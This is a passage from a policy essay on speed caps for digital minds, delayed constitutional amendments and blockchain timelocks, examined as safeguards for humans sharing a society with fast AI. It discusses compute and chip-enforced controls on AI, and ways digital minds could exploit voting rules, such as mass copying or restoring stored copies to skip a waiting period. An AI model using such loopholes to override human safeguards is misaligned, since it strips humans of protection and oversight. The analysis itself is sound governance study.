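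Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models similar limits on how much AI could accelerate different fields of research. The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. In a mixed society, a required human step would be such a bottleneck. It would slow both fast minds and numerous copies, whereas a speed cap slows only fast minds.

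### Aguirre's compute caps

The most detailed proposal for limiting how fast AI systems compute, in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), is meant instead to help stop companies and governments from building superintelligence. It would limit computing worldwide as a backstop. The chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests starting limits of 10^27 operations in total behind any output of an AI model and 10^20 operations per second while the model runs. As of March 2025, no existing AI system had used as many operations as the limit on the total. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second. Aguirre equates the reporting rate to very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million.

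The rate limit would let more efficient digital minds run faster. A mind that needed 10^15 operations per subjective second could run at up to 100,000 times human speed, while one that needed 10^18 could run at up to 100 times human speed. Nobody knows how many operations a digital mind will need, so a legislature could not tell in advance what speed ratio it was permitting.

The speed permitted by a fixed compute cap would also rise over time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If digital minds became more efficient at that rate, the same cap would let them run nearly 100 times faster after five years. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits might have to come down as algorithms improve, or might stop being useful. A cap on the speed ratio would hold speed to the same limit despite these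 improvements, provided somebody could measure the ratio.

But Aguirre's method of counting could cover parallel copies, which a speed cap misses. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts every computation that could have changed an output, including training and any earlier AI outputs that fed into it. The count goes back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. Suppose 100,000 minds, each needing 10^15 operations per subjective second, work at human speed and constantly read each other's drafts. If regulators treated the group as one system, it would run right at the rate limit, and after about 116 days without a significant human contribution it would also reach the limit on total computation. Read literally, the rule would require such a group to involve humans every few months. Aguirre did not write it for that purpose, and deciding which human changes were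 significant would cause many disputes.

Aguirre also lists a "speed limit" among the controls that chips could enforce. Whoever controlled the chips could stop a model from running faster than a chosen rate. This is the closest thing in the proposal to a speed cap on an individual mind.

### What slowing down costs a digital mind

If digital minds have experiences, a speed cap may also take something valuable from them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that when a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, subjective time is the right measure of how much it gains from living longer. On that view, slowing a mind from 1,000 to 10 times human speed takes away 99% of the life it would have had in any calendar period.

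The mind loses those years if its life will end at a fixed calendar date, but only has to wait for them if its life will end after a fixed amount of subjective time. If an em society lasts two calendar years, as Hanson's scenario suggests it might, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives 2,000 subjective years, while a mind at 10 times human speed lives only 20. But a mind that expects one subjective century of life still gets it at a lower speed, spread over more calendar time.

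Even then, waiting is risky, because wars, bankruptcies and hardware failures happen in calendar time. The table assumes a 1% chance per calendar year that something destroys the mind and all its backups.

| Speed ratio | Calendar length of a subjective century | Chance of surviving the century | Subjective years in two calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 days | 99.9% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10 years | 90% | 20 |
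| 1 | 100 years | 37% | 2 |

A fast mind that was nearly certain to complete a century of experience would probably not complete it if a cap slowed the mind to human speed, because it would be exposed to accidents for longer. Good protection against accidents would therefore reduce the harm of a cap. If the risk of a fatal accident were 0.01% a year, 99% of minds would survive the century even at human speed.

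If an operator replaces one fast mind with many slow ones, the total number of subjective years stays the same, but the original mind loses most of its years to new minds. Somebody who cares only about total welfare might see little wrong with the cap apart from the cost of memory. Shulman and Bostrom note that running faster benefits individuals who already exist, which gives it special importance in "person-affecting" ethics, where an act is good or bad because of what it does to particular people. On such views, the happiness of new copies does not make up for what the existing mind loses.

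Running more slowly also has benefits for digital minds. Calendar delays become shorter in subjective time, so they would wait less for new rights and for drafting errors to be corrected. Some of the value of speed comes from being faster than somebody else. Hanson expects ems to pay for speed in important negotiations because it lets them out-think their opponents. If both sides double their speed, each pays more and neither gains an advantage, so both might welcome a cap if each could trust the other to obey it.

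### Doubts about felt duration

The welfare argument depends on the premise that an experience counts for more if it lasts longer subjectively. Mogensen (2023) argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that no known account of subjective duration makes this plausible. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary, covers two accounts. One holds that an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts occur alongside it, but it is hard to see why a pain should be worse merely because thoughts are moving faster relative to the outside world. The other divides experience into frames, like a film, and holds that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might mean that pain fills more of the available time, but then the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time.

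Many people reply with a thought experiment. If a simulated person lives exactly the same day once on a fast computer and once on a slow one, the person cannot tell the difference. They conclude that the two days are equally good or bad. Mogensen denies that this follows. An unchanging pain that lasts two seconds is worse than the same pain lasting one, even though the two are indistinguishable in the sense that each instant of the shorter pain can be paired with an instant of the longer one that feels exactly like it.

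This is a good objection to the general principle, but digital computers may be a special case. One reader of the summary pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If nothing happens in the pauses, it is unclear why they should add any pleasure or pain. The dispute then depends on whether experience continues between steps, which no current theory of consciousness can settle.

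If Mogensen is right that the amount of pleasure in a life depends on clock time, a cap could benefit a happy mind. A pleasant subjective century would last ten calendar years at a ratio of 10 and only 37 days at 1,000, so the slower life would contain 100 times as much pleasure. Slowing a miserable mind would increase its suffering by the same factor. But the argument applies only to pleasant and unpleasant sensations, and a life contains other goods. A capped mind would still finish fewer books and see fewer of its plans completed in any calendar year.

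In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft put the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in morally relevant ways at 70%. Mogensen puts it at 10% to 30% and calls his estimate unstable. These figures are about animals, but suppose a similar probability applies to digital minds, with a 20% chance that subjective time is the right measure and an 80% chance that clock time is. On a simple weighted average, a clock hour of pleasure for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would count for about 200 times as much as an hour at human speed. Doubt on this scale reduces the expected welfare loss from a cap but does not make it negligible.

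### Is a cap unfair?

Humans already run at a ratio of 1, so a universal cap of 10 would restrict only digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For example, digital minds are easier to copy than humans, which may justify different rules on reproduction. They also think freedom of thought may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict the political speech of billionaires.

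Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a restriction by asking whether we would accept it for humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how often they did it. For speed, we might imagine a drug that made some people think 1,000 times faster. The rest of the population would probably object if legislators took it and rewrote the property laws in an hour, but would have much less reason to object if somebody took it at home to write symphonies.

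The comparison supports capping the speed of digital minds while they hold public office or negotiate foundational rules, but letting them run fast in private life. This would be fairer than a universal cap, but easy to get around. A digital legislator could run at no more than 10 times human speed in the chamber all week, then run at 1,000 times human speed over the weekend and return with five and a half subjective years of preparation. A universal cap would prevent this, but it would restrict every digital mind, including those with no interest in politics.

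The fairness of a cap also depends on how fast a mind could think before. A person who became an emulation and ran at human speed would think as fast as before, and might see the cap as withholding a benefit. An AI system that had always run at 1,000 times human speed could reasonably see the same cap as a harm. Engineers might avoid this complaint by creating minds content to run slowly. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it. A slow mind's contentment would be evidence that the cap caused it little distress, but much weaker evidence that the cap was fair.

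Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine the wider conflict in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). Many safety measures, such as confining, watching or altering AI systems, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans. They conclude that the tension is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare. Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* similarly argues that restricting the behaviour of near-future AI systems could harm them if they have welfare. A speed cap is a fairly mild restriction of this kind because it leaves a mind's goals and memories intact and a government can lift it later, whereas a mind whose goals have been rewritten may no longer want the old ones back.

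### Paying back lost time

Because a cap is reversible, a society could later make up for at least some of what the slowed minds lost. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and that the case is especially strong when they can be compensated after the danger has passed. Preserving copies of early AIs would let a society benefit them later, even if nobody could safely run them now.

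Suppose a cap limits a mind to 10 subjective years per calendar year for five calendar years, when it could have afforded to run at 1,000. The mind misses 4,950 subjective years. Ending the cap would not make up for them, because the mind would have been free to run fast from then on anyway. Somebody would have to buy it enough extra computing to live those years. That might be cheap, since Aguirre cites historical data showing that the cost of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. If the trend continued, the missing years would cost about a sixth as much after five years as at the start.

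Some losses would be harder to compensate for. Friends might have died, and a mind could not influence a political decision years after the vote. The minds would also have to trust the people who promised to pay. A stored copy cannot sue, and the government that made the promise might no longer exist when the payment was due. Setting aside the money when the cap begins, in a fund that the government cannot spend on anything else, would make the promise more credible. But a fund that had to last for decades would need legal protection, probably in the same foundational rules that the cap was meant to keep stable.

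## What delayed amendment has done in human constitutions

Many countries delay constitutional amendments, either for a fixed period or until after an election. Their history can show whether the delays have stopped amendments that quicker rules would have allowed, and how politicians have worked around the delays. But everyone in those countries thinks at about the same speed, so we can't learn from their history how a 90-day wait would affect minds that experience it as 246 years.

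### Timing rules in constitutional texts

*Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (Albert 2016) divides rules on the timing of amendments into two groups. Deliberation requirements control how long people consider a proposal. A "floor" sets a minimum time before the deciding vote, and a "ceiling" sets a maximum. Some constitutions instead require an election between the proposal and the final decision. "Safe harbours" are periods when nobody may amend the constitution. They can cover emergencies, regencies, the first years of a new constitution, or the years after an amendment has failed or succeeded.

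In a society with digital minds, a floor on the time before an amendment can pass would be a waiting period. An intervening election would be a form of human-synchronized amendment. A safe harbour, which bars further amendments for a time after each successful one, would be an amendment rate limit. Human constitutions usually combine such rules with other requirements.

| Constitution | Timing rule | Votes needed |
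|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two votes on the same text, with a general election between them | Simple majority both times |
| Netherlands | Two readings, with an election of the lower house between them | Simple majority in each house, then two-thirds in each |
| Norway | One parliament receives the proposal and the next decides on it | Two-thirds, once |
| Italy | Each house votes twice, at least three months apart | Absolute majority in the second vote, and sometimes a referendum |
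| Greece | Two parliaments, with an election between them, and five years between revisions | Three-fifths in one parliament, absolute majority in the other |
| Canada (general procedure) | At least one year and at most three | Both houses of Parliament, and two-thirds of the provinces with half the population |

Requiring an election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment does not guarantee a long wait. A parliament could vote the day before an election, and its successor could vote again as soon as it met. Sweden's Instrument of Government lengthens the process by normally requiring at least nine months between the proposal's arrival in parliament and the election.

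Norway requires a vote on an amendment only after the next election. A proposal must be submitted during the first three years of a four-year parliament, and the next parliament accepts or rejects it without changing the wording. Members often file several versions of one proposal so that their successors have a choice.

Canada's one-year minimum waiting period ends early if every province has already voted for or against the amendment. A mixed society could copy this exception. If a human assembly had studied a proposal and voted on it, there would be little reason to make digital minds wait out the rest of the 90 days.

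An amendment can also delay its own effect, much as the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution delays changes in congressional pay. The Equal Rights Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1972, would have taken effect two years after ratification.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment also shows what can happen without a time limit on ratification. Congress proposed it in 1789, seven states had ratified it by 1873, and no other state did so until 1978. Michigan completed the process in 1992. Albert notes that four other old proposals are apparently still open, including one from 1861 that would have protected slavery. Digital minds could search a backlog like this one for a change that humans had stopped watching.

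### What comparisons between countries show

Political scientists have long tried to measure whether strict rules lead to fewer amendments. Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) was an early attempt, covering the 50 American states and 32 countries. Later researchers used their own measures and often disagreed about which constitutions were hardest to amend. Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022) reports that Lutz ranked the United States first, while Astrid Lorenz put Belgium first in a study of 39 constitutions.

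Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, concluded that amendment rules predict amendment less well than "amendment culture", meaning a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution. Across 790 past and present constitutions, none of the procedural rules they tested had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended, and some appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution, which they used as their measure of culture.

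American history gives this idea some support. The United States adopted four amendments in less than a decade during the Progressive Era, and some members of Congress wanted to make the process harder. The country has adopted none since 1992, although the required majorities have not changed.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) disputes Ginsburg and Melton's conclusion. A country's past amendment rate may reflect its past rules as well as its culture, especially if it kept the same procedure when it replaced its constitution. Including that rate in the statistical model can therefore hide the effect of the rules. Tsebelis also objects to the inclusion of dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the constitution.

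Tsebelis studied 94 democracies, scoring how strict each country's amendment procedure was and calculating the share of its democratic years in which it passed at least one amendment. The average country passed an amendment in 28% of those years. Countries with stricter procedures tended to amend less often, with a strictness score one standard deviation higher corresponding to an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower.

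Amendment rates also varied less among countries with strict rules, because strict rules kept amendments rare almost everywhere, while easy rules allowed frequent amendment without causing it. The relationship was clearer for important amendments, which Tsebelis identified using ratings from experts on each country. These results are reasonable evidence that amendment procedures matter in democracies, but they provide very little evidence about delay because of how Tsebelis calculated the scores. The table shows the scores for a country with a single legislative chamber.

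| Procedure | Strictness score |
|---|---|
| One vote by simple majority | 0.50 |
| One vote by simple majority, plus a delay of any length | 0.51 |
| One vote by two-thirds majority | 0.67 |
| One vote by simple majority, plus a referendum | 1.00 |
| Two votes by simple majority, with an election between them | 1.00 |

In Tsebelis's index of constitutional rigidity, a 90-day delay and a 20-year delay would each add 0.01. Tsebelis chose that number in advance as a token amount for minor provisions, so the study could not have found a large effect of delay. An intervening election adds 50 times as much, but only because a new parliament then votes a second time.

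Delay would be hard to separate from other requirements with any scoring system, because drafters treat these requirements as substitutes. Tsebelis found that 89% of countries where a single body approves amendments require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52% of countries where three bodies must approve. Countries also choose their own rules, so one that values stability may adopt a long delay and then amend rarely for other reasons.

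A Dutch amendment of the 1990s would have let voters overturn laws by referendum. It passed its first reading by simple majority, but after the 1998 election it needed two-thirds in each house. In May 1999 the Senate voted 49 to 26 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds required after the delay, though easily enough for a simple majority.

Slow amendment may also lead countries to replace the whole constitution. Tsebelis describes a study by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, which found that constitutions generally last longer if they are easier to amend, although extremely flexible ones may be at greater risk. Tsebelis doubts this result, partly because the study inferred flexibility from the number of amendments instead of reading the rules. If the result holds, a very slow procedure would give digital minds a reason to abandon the constitution.

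### Two votes in the American states

The American states are easier to compare because they share a federal constitution and much of their legal tradition. Ballotpedia's *Legislatively referred constitutional amendment, two-session requirements* lists nine states whose legislatures must always pass an amendment in two successive sessions before voters decide on it, and four where the requirement depends on the size of the legislature's vote or other factors. Eleven of the 13 states require an election between the two sessions.

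Between 2010 and 2024, legislatures in these states passed 132 amendments that needed a second vote. Of these, 47 (36%) failed in the second session, mostly because nobody brought them to a vote. Ballotpedia says that without the rule all 132 would have reached the ballot. That assumes legislators would have voted the same way if the first vote had been final. Some may have supported a doubtful amendment to please their voters, expecting the next legislature to drop it. The rule may also have discouraged some proposals from being made, and the count would not include those.

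A better test would compare amendment rates in states with and without the rule. The pattern is mixed. John Dinan's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States*, published by the Brennan Center, lists Tennessee, Kentucky, Indiana, Illinois and Vermont as the states that amend least often, about once every three or four years. Three of the five require two sessions. But New York also requires two, and a 2019 Show-Me Institute report ranks it among the ten states that amend most often, with just under two amendments a year. South Carolina, whose legislature must vote again after voters approve an amendment, averages more than four a year.

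The states differ in other ways that could explain these rates. Of the 35 that Dinan lists as requiring one session, 25 demand a supermajority in the legislature, compared with only four of the 15 that require two. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore mostly test delay against supermajorities rather than against having no protection at all. Vermont requires two sessions and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and it lets the legislature start amendments only once every four years. Any of these rules could explain its low rate.

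The clearest pattern in the data is that amendments fail more often when party control of the legislature changes between sessions. Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed in legislatures* reports that 17 of 21 amendments (81%) failed after such a change, compared with 27% when control stayed the same. The 21 amendments came from only seven elections in four states, so the 81% figure is less certain than it looks. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that new legislators matter more than time.

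### Elections that stopped amendments and elections that didn't

In 2021 and 2022, Pennsylvania's Republican legislature passed six proposed constitutional amendments for the first time, including one declaring that the state constitution contained no right to abortion and another on voter identification. Democrats won control of the state House in November 2022. None of the six passed both chambers a second time, so none reached the ballot.

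Most of these measures divided the parties, and on those the election did what supporters of the rule would want. But the rule also held up a measure that both parties supported, which would have let adults sue over sexual abuse they had suffered as children. An earlier version first passed in 2019, but state officials forgot to publish it as the constitution required, so the legislature had to start again. At the second vote, Republicans wanted to combine it with other amendments and Democrats wanted to pass it alone. The publishing error and this disagreement had delayed a popular measure for more than five years.

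In spring 2022, Sweden's parliament approved a constitutional amendment allowing tighter restrictions on groups involved in terrorism. The governing Social Democrats lost power after the September election, and the new parliament approved the amendment again in November. Both main blocs supported it, so the second vote was a formality. Second votes in New York have usually been formalities too: between 2010 and 2024, 16 of 17 amendments passed their second vote.

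Even when an amendment fails after an election, the voters may not have intended to reject it. People choose representatives for many reasons, and few read the pending amendments first. A separate vote on the amendment gives clearer evidence of what they want. Italy held one in 2016, when prime minister Matteo Renzi tried to reduce the powers of the Senate. Both houses approved the change twice, with the required three-month gap, which gave opponents time but did not stop the amendment. Voters then rejected it in the referendum.

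### Emergency procedures

Spain forbids anyone to begin a constitutional amendment during war or a state of emergency. *Emergency Unamendability*, by Albert and Roznai, describes how such bans can stop leaders from exploiting a crisis but can also stop a country from changing a rule that makes the crisis worse. Greece requires a five-year gap between revisions, with no exception for emergencies. It completed a revision in 2008, so it could not revise its constitution again until 2013, after the worst years of its debt crisis.

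In Finland, a constitutional amendment normally has to wait until after the next election, when it needs two-thirds of the votes. But if five-sixths of the members voting declare it urgent, the current parliament can adopt it immediately by two-thirds. Parliament did this in 2018 to allow new intelligence laws before the April 2019 election. In July 2024 it used the same procedure for a temporary law allowing border guards to turn away asylum seekers. That law departed from the constitution without changing its text, and it passed by 167 to 31, two votes more than the five-sixths it needed.

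Portugal's parliament must normally wait five years between constitutional revisions, but four-fifths of its members can vote to begin one sooner. Three of the seven revisions between 1982 and 2005 began this way. All three concerned European treaties or the International Criminal Court, and Portugal needed to meet a timetable set by other countries. A mixed society might face similar deadlines if digital minds elsewhere could change their rules faster.

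These thresholds protect people because a government can rarely reach four-fifths or five-sixths without help from its opponents. An assembly made up mostly of copies of one mind would lose that protection, because the copies would probably all vote the same way and could reach five-sixths on every question. This is another reason to let a mixed society shorten a wait only with a separate human majority, which could also be set at five-sixths.

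### Large packages and single-subject rules

A limit on the number of amendments makes each one more valuable, which encourages legislators to put more into it. Suppose an assembly has three groups of 30 members, and each group wants one change that would gain it three points but take one point from each of the other groups. Each change would lose by 60 votes to 30 on its own, but a package of all three would pass unanimously because every group would gain three points and lose only two. People without seats have no vote on the package, so if all 90 members were digital minds, it could also cancel human land titles without losing any support in the assembly.

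Several American states limit how many constitutional changes a legislature can propose, but they differ mainly in what they count. Colorado's legislature can propose changes to no more than six articles of the constitution per session, according to a footnote in the table of state procedures that Dinan compiles for the Council of State Governments. Kentucky allows four amendments on one ballot, but each can change as many articles and sections as its purpose requires. Colorado's limit is harder to avoid by combining proposals, though a legislature could still rewrite all six articles completely.

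Bundling amendments into packages can also make a rate limit look more effective than it is. Tsebelis counts all the amendments that a country passes in one year as a single event, because parliaments usually vote on them together. If a country replaced five small annual amendments with one large amendment every five years, its recorded rate would fall by 80%, even if it changed just as much of the constitution.

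Single-subject rules require each proposal to deal with one matter, so that people can accept one change and reject another. Florida applies such a rule to amendments proposed by citizens, but not to those proposed by its Constitution Revision Commission, which meets every 20 years. In 2018 the commission put a ban on offshore oil drilling and a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces in one amendment. About 69% of voters approved it, but the result did not show how many of them wanted both bans.

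Courts can enforce these rules even after a popular vote. In 2019, about 74% of Pennsylvania voters approved an amendment on crime victims' rights. The state's Supreme Court struck it down two years later because it combined several changes that required separate votes. Judges have to decide how broad a single subject can be, and nearly any set of clauses fits under a heading such as "property". In a society of humans and digital minds, humans would have good reason to want some of those judges to be human.

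Some packages are compromises that would lose support if they were divided. In 1987 Canada's federal and provincial leaders negotiated the Meech Lake Accord, which combined recognition of Quebec as a distinct society with changes to the Senate, the Supreme Court and the amendment rules. Some parts needed the consent of every province, while others needed fewer provinces but had a three-year deadline. The government's chief constitutional adviser concluded that the whole package had to meet both requirements. Parliament and eight of the ten provinces, with almost 95% of the population, approved it. Newfoundland then withdrew its approval after a change of government, and the Accord failed in 1990 because two provinces had not ratified it by the deadline.

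Separating the parts might have saved some of them, but the leaders had accepted them as a single deal. Albert also thinks the deadline may have encouraged brinkmanship, because each vote still needed became more valuable as time ran out. Digital minds would have the same incentive to hold out, and if they were running 1,000 times as fast as humans, they could spend nearly three subjective years bargaining on the last day.

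A single-subject rule also slows change under a rate limit. If a society needed ten unrelated changes and could make only one a year, the last would take effect about nine calendar years after the first, or 9,000 subjective years at a ratio of 1,000. Allowing more single-subject amendments each year, perhaps with a maximum length for each, would reduce this delay without permitting huge packages.

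### When the same minds vote twice

The difference between 81% and 27% in the American states depends on turnover. Elections replaced enough legislators to change the majority party, and the new majority did not want its predecessor's amendments. Digital minds that do not age could still lose elections, but only if voters changed their minds or new voters joined the electorate. If a digital faction could create enough copies to win every election, it would never lose control, and a second vote would be close to a formality however long the wait.

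Hanson's ems would have the opposite problem, because all the ems who cast the first vote would retire during a 90-day wait. The second vote would come from a new generation of ems but almost the same humans, a combination with no parallel in the history of human constitutions.

A second vote by the public can change the result without new officeholders. Nevada is the only state that requires citizens' amendments to win two successive general elections, according to Ballotpedia's *Two election approval for ballot measures*. About 53% of its voters approved an amendment introducing open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2022, but about 53% voted against it in 2024. Some people may have changed their minds, but far more people voted in 2024, a presidential election year, so a different electorate may explain the result. Unless they had been built to keep the same goals, digital minds could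 also change their minds, and 246 subjective years would give them plenty of time to do so.

Albert considers a much longer delay, in which an amendment could not become final until 20 years after its proposal. A new generation would then help confirm what the previous one had started. Albert calls a minimum of this length unusual and notes that the average national constitution lasts only 19 years, so a country might replace its constitution before the amendment could become final. Among minds that do not die, the same individuals could vote at both ends of the 20 years, which would test whether they still held the same opinion but not whether anyone else had come to share it.

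They could avoid even that test by each storing a copy on the day of the first vote and restarting it for the second. The copies would have had no time to reconsider, so the amendment procedure would have to require that the minds casting the second vote had lived through the wait.

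## Time delays in blockchain governance

Like many countries, blockchain organizations delay changes to their rules, but software enforces the delay, and it applies to trading programs that act within seconds as well as to humans. These organizations govern money rather than rights, and none has members who experience years in the time that others experience days. Still, their record shows what calendar delays can do when some parties are much faster or more attentive than others.

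### Votes that change code

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep, so no single operator can rewrite it. Ethereum, which hosts most of the organizations discussed here, adds a block of new transactions about every 12 seconds. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and transfer it when certain conditions are met, without needing a clerk or judge to approve the transfer.

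A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, uses smart contracts to manage a shared treasury or a financial service. Its members usually get one vote for each token they hold. Anyone can buy these tokens, and members can assign their votes to delegates. A successful vote can often replace the DAO's code, including the code that counts votes, so such a vote resembles a constitutional amendment more than an ordinary business decision.

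If every digital mind had a vote, a mind could gain votes by copying itself. Token voting avoids this problem because copying a mind would not give it more tokens. But anyone rich enough can buy a majority of the tokens, and the sellers don't need to know what the buyer plans to do with them.

### From proposal to execution

A timelock is software that holds an approved change for a set time before anyone can execute it. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, had a fairly typical governance procedure in 2021 that took about seven days.

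| Stage | Length | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| A token holder submits the exact code of the change | Seconds | Read it |
| Review | 2 days | Study the code and gather votes |
| Vote | 3 days | Vote against it |
| Anyone asks the contract to check the result and start the clock | Seconds | Nothing |
| Timelock | 2 days | Withdraw their money, or cancel the change if they have that power |
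| Anyone triggers the change | Seconds | Nothing |

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 2024 data on 48 large DAOs. Of the 24 that voted directly on the blockchain, nine had no delay between approval and execution, and the rest had delays of one to three days. With a two-day delay, a proposal that passes on a Friday evening can take effect on Sunday evening, when many of the people it affects are not at work.

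The DAOs also differed in who could cancel a proposal. Among those that voted on the blockchain, 11 gave a veto to a committee or account, and nine let the author of a proposal withdraw it. Aave, another lending service, had cancelled nine proposals after they passed. The other 24 DAOs voted on a separate website and mostly relied on a trusted group to carry out the result. Such a group could stop a proposal by doing nothing.

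Under a timelock, a change takes effect after the delay unless someone stops it. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay does not by itself prevent an unsafe change. It helps most when someone can detect the problem and someone has the authority to stop the change.

### Time to leave

Users who cannot stop a change may still be able to withdraw their money before it takes effect. The time they have to do so is called the exit window. It matters most on layer 2 networks, which process transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and post the results back to it. An operator who can change a network's contracts may be able to take or freeze its users' money.

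L2BEAT, a research group that monitors these networks, rates them by how much control their operators keep. In *The Stages Framework*, it sets the following minimum exit windows.

| Rating | Minimum exit window | Who can act without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | None | Operators |
| Stage 1 | 7 days | A security council of at least eight members, if 75% agree |
| Stage 2 | 30 days | The council, but only for errors that can be proved on the blockchain |

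At Stage 2, users get 30 days to leave even if a DAO has voted for the change. L2BEAT treats the vote and the right to leave as separate protections, because the voters may not be the people whose money is at risk.

Most networks fall short of this standard. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) found that about 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window, and that in about half, somebody could freeze withdrawals. IPTF, an Ethereum group that documents designs for private transactions, notes that an operator who can upgrade a contract instantly can also remove its exit mechanism. A right to leave therefore needs at least as much protection as the rules that might make someone want to leave.

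The exit window can also be much shorter than the delay. An older assessment of the layer 2 network Arbitrum, published on the DAO voting website Tally, describes an upgrade route with delays of three, seven and three days, totalling 13 days, but an exit window of only two days. Withdrawing money takes time too, so users who wait until the last week of the delay may be too late.

L2BEAT's published reasoning about another delay, the challenge period, also follows the response-time condition. Some layer 2 networks accept a posted result as correct unless somebody proves it wrong within this period. An attacker who controlled most of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm transactions, could keep such a proof off the blockchain. People would need about six days to detect this, agree on a version of Ethereum without the attackers, write the software and switch to it. They would need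 one more day to submit the proof, for a total of seven days.

In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 to five days. L2BEAT had decided that Stage 1 networks need not survive an attack by a majority of validators, since their users already had to trust a security council that could act instantly. It allowed one day for outbidding a weaker censor and four days for network failures, eight times the 12 hours that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had suggested based on Ethereum's worst past incidents. A society of humans and digital minds would have to make a similar choice, because the right length for a waiting period depends on which emergencies humans need to survive while it runs.

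Arbitrum's challenge period was meant to last seven days but lasted six days and eight hours. Its developers had assumed that Ethereum would add a block about every 13 seconds, but Ethereum later moved to 12. Any delay counted in machine steps will shrink when the machines get faster. If a society defined its 90-day wait as a number of processor cycles, chips that ran twice as fast would reduce it to 45 days.

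### A delay that grows with opposition

Lido has a more flexible delay. The service lets people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum without running the equipment themselves. Depositors hand over ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive a token called stETH. Voting rights come with a separate token, LDO, so LDO holders can change the rules that protect other people's deposits, much as a digital majority might change the rules that protect humans.

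Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* reported on a vote, due to close on 30 June 2025, to give depositors a way to delay or block approved proposals. An approved proposal now normally waits three days. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a contract. Once they have locked 1% of the total, the delay rises to five days, and it grows to as many as 45 days as more stETH is locked. At 10%, they trigger a "rage quit", which blocks execution until the objectors have withdrawn their money.

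Lido's *LIP-28*, the proposal that set out these thresholds, describes the delay as growing in proportion to the amount locked. If *s* is the percentage locked, between 1 and 10, this gives

delay in days = 5 + 40 × (*s* − 1)/9

| Share of deposits objecting | Calendar delay | Subjective delay at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1% | 5 days | 14 years |
| 3% | about 14 days | 38 years |
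| 5.5% | 25 days | 68 years |
| 10% | 45 days, then until objectors have left | at least 123 years |

Each early objector gives others more time to notice the amendment. This would help with the slowest step in the earlier land titles example, organizing and collecting signatures. It would also delay digital minds less than a fixed wait, because an amendment that no human minded could take effect in days, and only disputed ones would have to wait for months.

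The default delay would still have to be long enough for the first objectors to act. The humans in that example needed 11 days to notice and understand the amendment, even with AI assistants, so a three-day default would end before they knew they should object. A mixed society would also need to count objections from humans separately, because otherwise digital minds could extend the delay on any amendment that humans wanted.

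*LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, an early Lido design document, explains that depositors leaving one at a time had only a limited effect on the people in charge. By locking their tokens together, depositors can make a credible threat to leave, which gives them bargaining power.

Even so, leaving Lido can be slow. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns depositors that withdrawals depend on how quickly Ethereum lets validators stop work, and that some claims locked in the contract face a further wait of 60 to 180 days after a rage quit. The DAO can also go on approving proposals while it is blocked from executing them. Several could then be ready at once when execution resumes, and humans would have the same problem as the team that could study only one amendment at a time.

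### Attacks that got through

Beanstalk, a service that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day, and borrowed enough money to get a supermajority for a few seconds. The attacker voted, executed the change and repaid the loan in a single transaction. Cointelegraph's *Beanstalk Farms loses $182M in DeFi governance exploit* puts the protocol's loss at $182 million.

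The 24-hour wait started when the proposal was submitted. There was no delay between the deciding votes and the execution, so nobody could respond to the result. A waiting period that starts when somebody files an amendment has the same weakness. If digital minds could reach a majority and enact the change in the last second, humans would have spent the whole wait watching a proposal that seemed certain to fail.

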